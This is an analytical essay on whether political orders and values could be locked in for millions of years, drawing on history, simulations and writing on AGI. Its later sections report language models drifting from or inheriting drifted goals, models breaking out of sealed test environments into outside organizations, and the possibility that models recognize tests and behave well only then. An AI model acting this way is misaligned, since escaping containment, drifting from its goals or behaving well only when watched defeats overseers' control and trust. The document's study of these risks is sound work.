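The death of rulers seems to matter less than one might expect. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Sandberg described the calculation in a podcast interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). He used data on political leaders to estimate how age affects the chance of losing power, then removed that effect. Authoritarian rulers lasted about 12 years on average, so ending aging would extend their rule by about a third.

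A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because he ages. Few dictators die at home in bed, and most lose power to the people around them. If the risk were constant and ending ageing raised the average rule from 12 years to 16, ageing would account for about a quarter of the risk. Even without ageing, a dictator would then have only about a 1 in 500 chance of ruling for a century.

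However, an average can hide a few exceptional cases. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Against immortality?*, worries about the small share of dictators, perhaps 2 percent, who might keep control for more than 1,000 years. Suppose that, without ageing, 98 of 100 dictators rule for 16 years on average and the other two for 1,000. Those two would account for more years of dictatorship than the other 98 combined. In today's data, such dictators would look like ordinary ones who died in old age, so Sandberg's method could easily miss them.

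Ageing may also matter more now than in the past. Since 1950, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*.

A dictator's death rarely ends the dictatorship. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that most leadership changes create an opportunity for regime change, but death in office does not. Senior officials want to keep their privileges, so they have "a strong incentive to converge on the selection of a successor" (quoted in ScienceBlog).

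Simulations in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) suggest that regimes can far outlast their rulers. Half of the simulated full autocracies took more than about 69 years to become democracies, long enough for five or six dictators to rule for 12 years each. The difference was much larger in China, where the imperial order lasted more than two thousand years, while emperors' reigns averaged about 14 years if their half-life was 10 years.

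The evidence on generational replacement is weaker. Sandberg calls the research on whether science advances one funeral at a time mixed, since some scientific revolutions succeeded before the older scientists died. Customs can also change within a lifetime. Many of the Chinese mothers who stopped binding their daughters' feet must have had bound feet themselves.

### Internal conflict

In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, James Bennett simulates Old World states, and all of the largest ones fall to internal crises. The model divides each state's people into farmers and a smaller class of warriors, who live on 5 percent of what the land can support. As long as the state expands, new land provides for more warriors. Eventually strong neighbours or the difficulty of supplying a distant army stop the expansion, but the state's population keeps growing. Once the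 number of warriors in any region reaches 85 percent of what the region can support, the state splits into two factions that fight a civil war.

Size does little to prolong an empire's life, because conquering distant provinces barely relieves the crowding at its centre. Small states that start with few people and no rivals last about 500 years. The states that form from their civil wars last only about 200 years, because they start with larger populations.

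Bennett's simulation accounts for 73 percent of the variation in where large states existed over three thousand years. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that too many warriors caused real empires to fall, because Bennett built the 85 percent rule into the simulation and the crises follow from that assumption. The simulation also doesn't allow nomads to conquer farming states, so it could not produce anything like the Mongol conquest of China.

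In another model, from *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014), inequality between factions destabilizes a state. Each faction can cooperate or defect. Cooperating factions pool their resources and divide them according to political power. A defector keeps its own resources but incurs a penalty. Power grows with resources, so the strongest faction's share tends to increase until some of the others would do better by defecting.

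Suppose five factions each produce 20 units a year, and a faction that defects keeps 12. The leader has 46 percent of the power, and the others have 15, 14, 13 and 12 percent. If everyone cooperates, they divide the 100 units in those proportions, and nobody gains by defecting. If the leader then takes one more percentage point of power from the weakest faction, that faction's share falls to 11 units, and it would do better by defecting.

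| Faction | Power | What it would get by staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 11% | 11.0 of a pool of 100 | Defects |
| Next weakest | 13% | 11.7 of a pool of 80 | Defects |
| Middle | 14% | 11.1 of a pool of 60 | Defects |
| Second strongest | 15% | 9.7 of a pool of 40 | Defects |
| Leader | 47% | 20 | Has nobody left to lead |

The second strongest faction was getting 15, more than the 12 it could get alone, but it still leaves once the others have gone. By taking one more point, the leader has reduced its own income from 46 to 20. In Lawson and Oak's model, a state is therefore least stable when its leader is most powerful. After a collapse, power gradually evens out, and the factions start to cooperate again.

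Sudden collapses still occurred when Lawson and Oak varied the model, for example by adding chance events or biasing factions towards their previous choices. With too much randomness, though, the factions could neither form a state nor leave it together.

The historical evidence is less convincing. Lawson and Oak give examples of powerful states that broke up, such as Alexander the Great's empire after his death in 323 BC, but they acknowledge that they chose examples to fit their argument. A fair test would also count powerful states that stayed together.

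"Collapse" here means serious internal unrest, which institutions may survive. One example is the disorder after Akhenaten's reign in Egypt, when the older religious order returned. Much internal conflict is over who should rule, so the winners may keep the values they grew up with. But such conflict can also destroy the rules. Constitutions, for instance, were more likely to end after a coup than after a defeat in war.

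Power-sharing might help orders last. Lawson and Oak found that two factions that plan ahead both do better if they take turns leading, although each is tempted to seize the lead for itself. They compare this to democratic parties alternating in office. In *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, full democracies also lasted about three times as long as full autocracies. Fewer than 1 percent of autocracies survived 287 years, while democracies took 1,450 years to fall to that survival rate. The figure for democracies calls for caution because no modern democracy is nearly that old.

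### Cultural drift

Cultural drift is change that builds up through chance and copying errors. Models of drift usually assume that people inherit their values rather than work them out. *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, describes the standard assumption that people take their values from cultural ancestors, whom they choose according to a few simple biases.

Suppose a community has two equally attractive customs, and each of N people copies the custom of a random member of the previous generation. If a share x of people have the first custom, the share in the next generation will be x on average, with a standard deviation of

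√(x(1 − x)/N)

When people are evenly split between two customs, chance typically shifts each custom's share by 5 percentage points per generation among 100 people, but by only 0.05 points among a million. One custom eventually disappears by chance. From an even split, this takes about 1.4N generations on average, where N is the number of people others learn from. That is roughly 870 years for a band of 25, 17,000 years for 500 officials and 35 million years for a million people. A large society that copies a small elite can therefore drift much faster than its population suggests.

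People also introduce new customs by mistake. If one learner in 1,000 creates a new version that is as attractive as the old one, a population of N people produces N/1,000 new versions per generation. Each has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing all the others. A new version therefore takes over about once every 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years, whatever the size of the population. Doubling the rate of mistakes would halve that interval.

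Purely random change is hard to find in the historical cases. Hillel and Zhu Xi deliberately changed how people read old texts. The Tiv changed their genealogies without noticing, but the changes matched new circumstances. Handaxes varied less in size than random copying errors would have produced. Random drift may have changed many small customs that nobody recorded, but there is little evidence that it ended any of the orders in the table.

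Hanson thinks drift is now a serious threat. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine or disease weakened any culture that adopted harmful customs, and its neighbours soon replaced it. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, and cultures rarely die because of peace and wealth, so harmful customs can spread uncorrected. His main example is low fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to dominate within a few centuries. He thinks their descendants would then drift too. He has since written that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find new ways to adapt.

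Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than the definition above, to include changes that activists deliberately promote and a return to habits that farming societies had suppressed. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* says one of his main premises is that selection between cultures matters more than selection within them. It follows the argument up to this point but expresses confusion about why drift is a problem. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants has reason to care.

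His argument depends heavily on how often neighbours replaced failing peasant cultures, and the post gives no data on this. Fertility is also a doubtful example of drift in the narrow sense, since many couples choose to have fewer children because contraception is available or children are expensive.

### How the causes interact

Isolation protects an order from conquest, but it also removes a reason to correct its failures. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. Its rulers could neglect this weakness for generations, which left them in greater danger when an American fleet arrived in 1853. The government hurried to rearm, and the Tokugawa shogunate fell 15 years later.

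Enemies can also make a state stronger. In Bennett's simulation, states that face a more efficient army improve their own, and the largest empires can form only because steppe nomads put this pressure on their neighbours. Without the nomads, states would have faced fewer threats but would also have been weaker.

Removing ageing could also make other dangers worse. Sandberg points out that the powerful people around a dictator may tire of waiting their turn, and they would wait much longer under a ruler who didn't age. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models how the flow of accurate information to a long-serving dictator breaks down and the economy suffers. Sandberg's estimate of four extra years leaves out such effects.

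### Adding up the hazards

If several causes can each end an order, their yearly hazards add. With four causes, the chance of surviving a year is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄), which is very close to 1 − (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) when the hazards are small. If the hazards are constant, the order's average lifespan in years is one divided by their sum.

The empires Arbesman studied lasted 220 years on average, which implies that their risk of ending from all causes combined was about 0.45 percent a year. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed. This section assumes, for illustration, that outside competition accounts for 50 percent of that risk, internal conflict for 30, succession for 15 and drift for 5.

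| What someone removes | Hazard left | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 220 years |
| Outside competition | 50% | 440 years |
| … and internal conflict | 20% | 1,100 years |
| … and succession | 5% | 4,400 years |
| … and four-fifths of drift | 1% | 22,000 years |

For an order to last a million years on average, the total hazard would have to fall by a factor of about 4,500. In this example, even if the order were perfectly protected against the three largest causes, the hazard from drift would still have to fall by a factor of more than 200. With an average of a million years, an order would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. For a 90 percent chance, the total hazard would have to fall by a factor of about 43,000.

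These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The hazards are constant. In Bennett's simulation they are not, since isolated states are safe for centuries and then reach a crisis at about the same age.
- The causes are independent, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. If ending outside competition doubled the hazard from internal conflict, the average life would rise from 220 years to only 275, not 440.
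- An order ends when its state does, although values can outlast a state or change within one.
- There are no other causes. A disaster that ends a given state once in a million years, on average, would hardly affect a table of empires, but it would be enough to limit the average life to a million years.

The historical record is too short to rule out causes that end empires very rarely. The 168 empires in Ciliberti's data lasted about 50,000 years in total. If a cause had a one-in-a-million chance of ending an empire each year, the chance that it would have ended even one of them is about 5 percent.

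## Could values be locked in worldwide with ordinary technology?

If one government came to rule the whole world and nothing else changed, competition between states would end, but leaders would still age and die, and people would still run every ministry, school and police station. If outside competition is a separate danger that doesn't make the others worse, ending it might roughly double how long a political order lasts, which is still far from permanent. The best argument for expecting the order to last longer than that is that outside competition does make the other dangers worse.

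### A dictator's heirs

Totalitarian states try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives, and the main ones did not last long. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) asks whether they were bound to fail or just unlucky. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. To Caplan, this suggests that a totalitarian state can last only if it finds successors as committed as its founders.

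Competition makes such successors hard to produce, as Caplan explains in excerpts he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005). A state that wants to keep up with its rivals has to let its future leaders learn about them. Those leaders may then notice that people in freer countries live better, and lose faith in their own system. If the state keeps them ignorant, it falls dangerously behind. A world government would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals to keep up with, and its future leaders would see no richer country to envy.

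MacAskill makes a similar point that doesn't depend on a dictator. In a passage Overcoming Bias quotes, he writes that values would face much less pressure to change if the world converged on a single value system. One culture can grow relative to another by conquering it, attracting immigrants or having more children, but these all require at least two cultures.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that nobody could emigrate from a bad world government. The !Kung stayed equal partly because people could leave a camp if a bully took it over, and a world government would take away that option.

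Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). His chapter also gives estimates for particular conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
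| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The number of countries affects the risk by far the most. If the risk is 25 percent in a united world and 5 percent overall, Caplan must think there is at most a 20 percent chance that the world unites.

His overall estimate allows for inventions that would help with succession, which he considers the main technological danger, so his estimate for ordinary technology alone would presumably be lower. A thousand years is also a low standard for lock-in. If a regime's risk of ending were the same every year, it would need an average life of about 720 years to have a 25 percent chance of lasting 1,000, and it would still have effectively no chance of lasting a million.

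Others are less worried. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower than Caplan does. Somin guesses that even if a world government existed, its chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two would be far below 50 percent.

The historical evidence for Caplan's argument is thin, since it comes from a handful of regimes that also had problems at home. On Econlib (2010), he blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted Communists of Gorbachev's generation, who weren't ruthless enough to keep power. A world government would have less to fear from such people if they were half-hearted because they knew about the West, but it would have the same problem if the heirs of revolutionaries tend to be milder anyway. The first great relaxation of Soviet rule, after Stalin's death in 1953, probably owed little to the West's example, since Stalin's colleagues had feared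 him for years and had their own reasons to want the killing to stop.

### Tokugawa Japan

Every past society shared the world with others, but some had little contact with outsiders. The Tokugawa shoguns banned Christianity, stopped Japanese people from travelling abroad and, in 1639, expelled the Portuguese. From then until an American fleet arrived in 1853, the only Europeans they allowed to trade were the Dutch, whom they soon confined to a small artificial island at Nagasaki.

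The closure was only partial. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki, Korean embassies visited, and in 1720 the shogunate relaxed its restrictions on foreign books. The historian Ronald Toby argued in *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984) that the shoguns were managing their foreign relations rather than ending them.

Throughout those 214 years, one family supplied every shogun, Christianity remained illegal, and samurai kept their hereditary privileges. But the samurai turned from warriors into salaried officials, and many fell into debt to merchants who were supposed to rank below them. Scholars in the National Learning movement also encouraged a new reverence for the emperor, which the shogunate's enemies later used against it.

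The clearest change in values concerned infanticide. According to the historian Fabian Drixler's *Mabiki* (2013), many parents in eastern Japan once raised only two or three children and killed other newborns, and considered this responsible parenthood. Local governments and moralists campaigned against the practice, and in the nineteenth century more and more parents raised all their children. This shift began decades before the American fleet arrived, so foreign pressure can't explain it.

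In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin claimed that Tokugawa Japan deliberately went back to the sword after Japanese armies had used guns in huge numbers in the late sixteenth century. Jared Diamond repeated this famous story, and *AGI and Lock-in* relies on Diamond. If the story is true, a society without rivals can keep to a value even when doing so greatly weakens its military.

Historians of Japan have disputed this. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside where guns were common because farmers used them to protect crops from wild animals. The authorities regulated guns, and samurai continued to own and practise with them. Japan's guns did fall behind Europe's, but the simplest explanation is two centuries of peace. The story is therefore weak evidence that anyone locked in a preference for swords.

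### Tasmania

Tasmania's isolation lasted far longer. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. As far as archaeologists know, its few thousand inhabitants met nobody from elsewhere until a French expedition landed in 1772.

While cut off from mainland Australia, Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, and about 3,800 years ago they stopped catching fish, though they still gathered shellfish. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Joseph Henrich attributes this to their small population, which could no longer learn from the mainland.

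His critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that simple tools suited the way they got their food. The archaeologist Harry Allen had suggested in 1979 that they gave up fish because fattier foods, such as seals, were a better use of their time in a cold climate. The Tasmanians also adopted a new practice within the past few thousand years, paddling bark canoes to offshore islands.

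The Tasmanians' avoidance of fish may be better evidence about values than their tools are. In 1777, some Tasmanians refused fish from James Cook's expedition but kept the birds he gave them. If they had a taboo dating from when people there stopped catching fish, it was about 3,600 years old, and so had lasted slightly longer than the pharaonic order did. But people in Tasmania had eaten fish for thousands of years before they stopped, so isolation had not preserved the earlier custom.

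Tasmania also never had a single government or culture. The linguist Claire Bowern analysed old word lists in 2012 and found evidence of twelve languages in five groups, with no demonstrable relationship between the groups. The island had no outside competition, but its peoples could still fight, trade with and copy one another. Its history is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to values under a world government.

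### North Korea

North Korea is the closest modern example of a state that tries to keep rival values out. The same family has ruled since 1948, and power has passed from father to son twice. In his 2010 post, Caplan cited Kim Jong Il as a tyrant ruthless enough to stay in power. Kim died the following year, and the regime survived his death as it had survived his father's.

The Kims have managed succession with ordinary methods. They promoted a son, removed possible rivals and restricted what people could learn about other countries. Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in 2013, and a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films. Such a severe penalty suggests that North Korea's rulers fear the example of a richer society as much as Caplan would expect.

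Even so, the Kim family has kept power while changing the official values it used to justify its rule. The regime removed Marxism-Leninism from its constitution in 1992. After a famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, it tolerated private markets it had previously suppressed. In January 2024, Kim Jong Un renounced peaceful reunification with South Korea, a central aim of his father and grandfather, and the authorities tore down a monument to reunification in Pyongyang.

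The regime is 78 years old, only slightly older than the Soviet regime was when it fell. It shows that hereditary dictatorship can work in a modern state, but it is much too young to be evidence of lock-in.

### What a world government would still face

Totalitarian states have usually fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession, according to *Stable totalitarianism*. A world government would have no foreign wars, but it could still face resistance and failed succession, as the largest empires did in James Bennett's simulation.

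The Mongol Empire broke up after a succession dispute, and its rulers' values then diverged. Genghis Khan founded the empire in 1206, and by 1259 it stretched from Korea to eastern Europe. When the Great Khan Möngke died that year, two of his brothers fought over the throne, and the empire split into four parts. Kublai Khan's court in China favoured Tibetan Buddhism, while the Mongol ruler of Persia converted to Islam in 1295. No foreign army had been able to break up the empire, and its size made it harder to reunite.

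Modern governments can communicate across the world in seconds, so distance would be less of a problem for them than it was for the Mongols. Diversity might be a greater problem. Somin points out that a world government would have to impose common policies on peoples who differ far more than the citizens of any one country. A government that left those differences alone would not have locked in one set of values.

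Rival values can also develop inside a state. To Egypt's priests, Christianity was a competing order, but it began and spread within the Roman Empire. In 303, the emperor Diocletian launched the empire's harshest persecution of Christians. Ten years later, two of his successors granted Christians freedom of worship. So a world government could end competition between countries and still lose to a religion started by its own subjects.

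No state has ever ruled the world, so nobody can measure how long a world government would last. The lack of examples is not strong evidence that one is impossible, though. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a world government only recently became technologically feasible.

It is less clear how one would arise. Assadi suggests that a country could conquer the world if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to 15 percent, and he suggests that similar growth might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. The 95 percent figure is probably too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, which would take a country from 15 percent to only about 75 percent. Rivals with nuclear weapons and the remaining quarter of world output might still be impossible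 to conquer.

### Other ways to stop competition

Competition could also end without a world government. Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which might stop it from determining the future:

- A world government could ban practices that give people a military or economic advantage but that hardly anyone wants.
- Separate states could coordinate well enough to enforce such bans themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules without any outside authority. On a larger scale, governments agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
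- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors.

Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could choose their future without a world government, strong coordination, or a strong defensive advantage. Suppose someone gives the first a 30 percent chance, and each of the others a 30 percent chance if those before it are absent. The chance of having none of them is 0.7³, or about 34 percent.

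These conditions would have different effects on values. A world government could impose one set of values on everybody. States that coordinated would need to agree only on what to ban. A strong defensive advantage could preserve many value systems, each within its own borders. Continued competition might also lock in values eventually. Assadi suggests that if technology stopped advancing, the practices most advantageous at that point might remain dominant indefinitely.

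MacAskill wants people to reflect on their values for a long time before making any of them permanent, and he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. In his review on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson warns that institutions powerful enough to limit competition could themselves freeze values. He expects values to converge much faster under such institutions than under competition. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they want today's values to win and fear that those values would otherwise lose.

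MacAskill partly acknowledges the difficulty. He says people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the "lock-in paradox." Caplan's related worry is that exaggerated fears of global catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government that later turns totalitarian.

Hanson gives good reason to expect that a powerful central body would make the world's values more alike, but less reason to expect that those values would then stay fixed. People would still run that body, and he himself argues that long-lived organizations often change their values greatly. Central control can even make change easier. Akhenaten used it to shut down cults throughout Egypt, and a new leader of a world government might be able to change the rules for everyone.

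People have preserved some rituals, offices and marriage rules for 2,000 years or more with ordinary technology, often under several governments. A worldwide order without rivals might last as long, or somewhat longer. But even if it lasted 3,500 years, as the pharaonic order did, that would be only 0.35 percent of a million years. There is no historical evidence that people can make values permanent while each generation still has to learn them from the last.

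## Would advanced technology remove the limits?

People have to teach their values to their children and often fail, whereas a computer can copy a file exactly. Some writers on AI therefore think that values could one day last far longer than any in the historical record.

The sceptical view is a simple induction: values have changed in every society so far, so they will keep changing. The reply, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman develop in most detail, amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

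1. Past orders changed because of causes that we can identify.
2. AGI would make it possible to remove each of those causes.
3. No other cause strong enough to end an order would remain.
4. So values could last for millions of years.

A prediction based on the past can fail when someone removes a cause of the pattern. Smallpox had killed people for many centuries when Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and anyone who expected it to do so forever would have been wrong. But influenza persists despite vaccines in use since the 1940s, because the virus keeps changing.

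In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in a slot. The analogy shows that unpredictable change can end, but it doesn't show that history works the same way, because a roulette wheel is designed to stop.

### Were the causes of past change identifiable?

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four sources of instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Most of the endings in the historical cases fit at least one of them.

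However, the list is about governments, and values can change while a government stays in place. Hillel and Zhu Xi changed what people took old texts to require without overthrowing a government. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds other causes of change: no government has been able to monitor everything that happens in its territory, and most governments today want to improve their societies rather than keep them as they are. The first premise is therefore better supported for states than for values.

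### Storing values exactly

Digital error correction could prevent the copying mistakes that build up over generations. Suppose a computer stores nine copies of one bit, the smallest unit of data, in different places. Once a year it compares them and corrects any that differ from the majority. Even if each copy had a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a year, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million years. The bit would have about a 99 percent chance of surviving a million years. With fifteen copies, the chance of losing it over that time would be less than one in a million.

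This assumes that the errors are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy most of them.

An institution could also store much more than text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds, either simulations of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. MacAskill's essay describes how a government might use such a system to enforce a constitution:

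- Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- Give it the power to enforce the constitution, for instance by designing all military and police robots to obey it.
- Keep copies in many places.
- Reload the original from time to time, to check that newer systems still have the same goals.

A government with advanced technology could question the original interpreter, whereas the rabbis who had to decide about electric light could only study the words of Exodus. MacAskill compares questioning the original interpreter to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

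But the original would know nothing about what had happened since. Somebody would have to explain the situation, and the explanation might affect its answer. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes waking several copies, giving each the facts and arguments in a different order, and comparing their judgements. If they disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a merely tolerable option and keep its systems away from the subject in future.

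At the extreme, a society could halt philosophy, or technological progress altogether, so that it never faced a case its founders had not considered. This would make its values much easier to keep fixed. But the society would be bleak, and if it halted progress too early, it might never be able to leave Earth.

### Rulers and successors

AI systems would not age, and copies could replace any that an accident destroyed. Ending ageing might not prolong a dictator's rule by much on its own, since he would still have rivals for his position. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would presumably have been more loyal than other people, although they might have disagreed about which of them should rule.

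Values could persist even if people went on dying. After AGI, most new minds would probably be artificial, and their designers could choose what those minds wanted. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks a dictator with this power wouldn't need a police state, because the population would sincerely support him.

Adults might also be able to alter their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of his faith, so that no evidence would change his mind. MacAskill expects that communities could also press their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of views the community considers unacceptable. A caste that now punishes families when a member marries outside it could instead demand that its young people rid themselves of the desire to do so.

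This kind of lock-in doesn't require a dictator. If each generation improves on its parents' morality partly because it doesn't fully inherit their values, then parents who designed their children to agree with them would end that improvement, whatever their intentions.

### Loyal staff and a dominant power

A rebellion usually needs the help of people the government depends on, such as soldiers who join it or refuse to stop it. A government staffed by loyal AI systems would not depend on such people. A few rebellions succeed despite resistance from the government's supporters, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would be impossible against a strong enough government. A government that dominant would also have no serious foreign rivals to intervene against it. New technology would be less of a threat too, because an invention would be unlikely to help a tiny faction defeat an opponent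 that controlled nearly everything.

In an extreme case, a separate AI system would watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together may match the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. A hundredfold fall would bring the cost to about 7 percent of the world's 2022 output.

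A dominant power might need much less surveillance than this. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Natural disasters would matter more over a million years than they have in recorded history. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing extinction or a permanent collapse. If that chance stayed constant, human civilization would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years without such a disaster. AI systems would be harder to destroy. The worst asteroid impacts and eruptions would kill people mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sunlight returned.

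The second premise says that each cause could be removed, but a lasting order would have to remove them all at once, and the remedies could interfere with one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are unsure how much control a dominant power would need, mainly because of cybersecurity. A hack that did limited damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage in a centralized one.

### Do current AI systems keep to their aims?

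Error correction can keep a system's data intact, but the system still has to learn about the world, and its goals might shift as it learns. The proposed solution is to reset systems often to a thoroughly tested state, and to have other systems supervise those that need to run longer.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether language models keep to an assigned goal. The models managed a simulated investment fund and had to maximize profit, despite pressure from messages and news to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, all the newer models kept almost perfectly to their goal, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and showed it the record of GPT-4o-mini's decisions. Several adopted the drift, and across all the settings only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

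This is a problem for an institution that relies on resets. The newer models were in their normal state when they took over, but inherited the records of a system that had gone wrong. The experiments were small, usually with ten runs per condition, and companies have since released stronger models. But *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes goal drift as hard to detect and correct because it emerges gradually from actions that each look reasonable.

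The companies' own reports are mixed. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it was less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its models and those of other developers had broken into outside organizations from test environments that should have been sealed, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports. The rating was still "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the November rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

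When OpenAI announced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In October, the research page *Alignment* listed a new Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and in the company's own use. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, partly to raise its alignment standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

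Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. But it acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The first possibility would weaken any scheme that relies on loyalty tests, because a disloyal system could behave well whenever it recognized one.

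Nobody could staff a permanent institution with today's AI systems, but this is only weak evidence that nobody ever could. A dominant power could use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a competitive market, and it would need only human-level systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if alignment proves impossible, misaligned AI systems will end up in control, rather than people carrying on as before.

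### Do undying things keep their values?

In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. His examples include long-lived firms and cities, software, and people, whose values change during their lifetimes. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it, and it "rots", or gradually stops working properly.

Advanced technology could remove some of the limits. Firms change partly because they replace their staff, and software changes because people edit it. An institution that could reset its staff and forbid edits would avoid both sources of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the related point that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

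Rot is a harder objection to answer. An old program often fails without anyone touching it, because the machines and programs around it have changed. Like the program's owner, an institution could update its systems, which risks changing their goals, or stop the world around them from changing, which requires enormous power. Hanson doubts that anyone would get that much power. The only scenario he considers remotely adequate is a single AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of it.

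He also doubts that an AI's values would form a separate module that could stay fixed while the rest of the system learned. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that they might not, so it relies heavily on resets and supervision.

### Causes nobody has thought of

The third premise is the hardest to support because it is about everything that the list of causes leaves out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no credible specific objection to total stability, but they concede that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Their confidence varies with the claim:

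| Claim | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| AGI could preserve detailed information about values | The argument seems solid |
| A dominant institution could resist disruption | The argument seems solid |
| AI systems could be loyal and stay loyal | Somewhat less certain |
| An institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to | More likely than not |
| A civilization on Earth could be stable for millions of years | Especially confident, since it could stop changing altogether |
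| A society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside aliens | More likely than not |

Aliens are an exception because they might be at least as powerful as the institution when the two first meet. Hanson thinks the meeting would happen in roughly a billion years, which would leave plenty of time for a lock-in lasting millions of years.

The third premise would be very hard to confirm from experience. For the order to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, all the remaining causes together must have no more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of ending it each year. Researchers would need about 30 million years without a failure to establish a rate that low by observation alone, with 95 percent confidence. They might simulate thousands of institutions for thousands of years each, but a simulation would include only the dangers its designers had thought of, or that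 arose from those.

The sceptic has little historical evidence either. Every order in the historical record relied on people who aged, died and had to teach their successors, so we can infer little from it about how often an order without those weaknesses would fail.

### Turmoil before stability

AGI might unsettle values long before it locked them in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if AI systems thought and invented much faster than people, wars and shifts of power might speed up in proportion, and people could live through great upheaval in a single year. They think this would give rulers a strong reason to invest in stability, if only to survive. But past rulers also had strong reasons to want stability, and many failed to achieve it.

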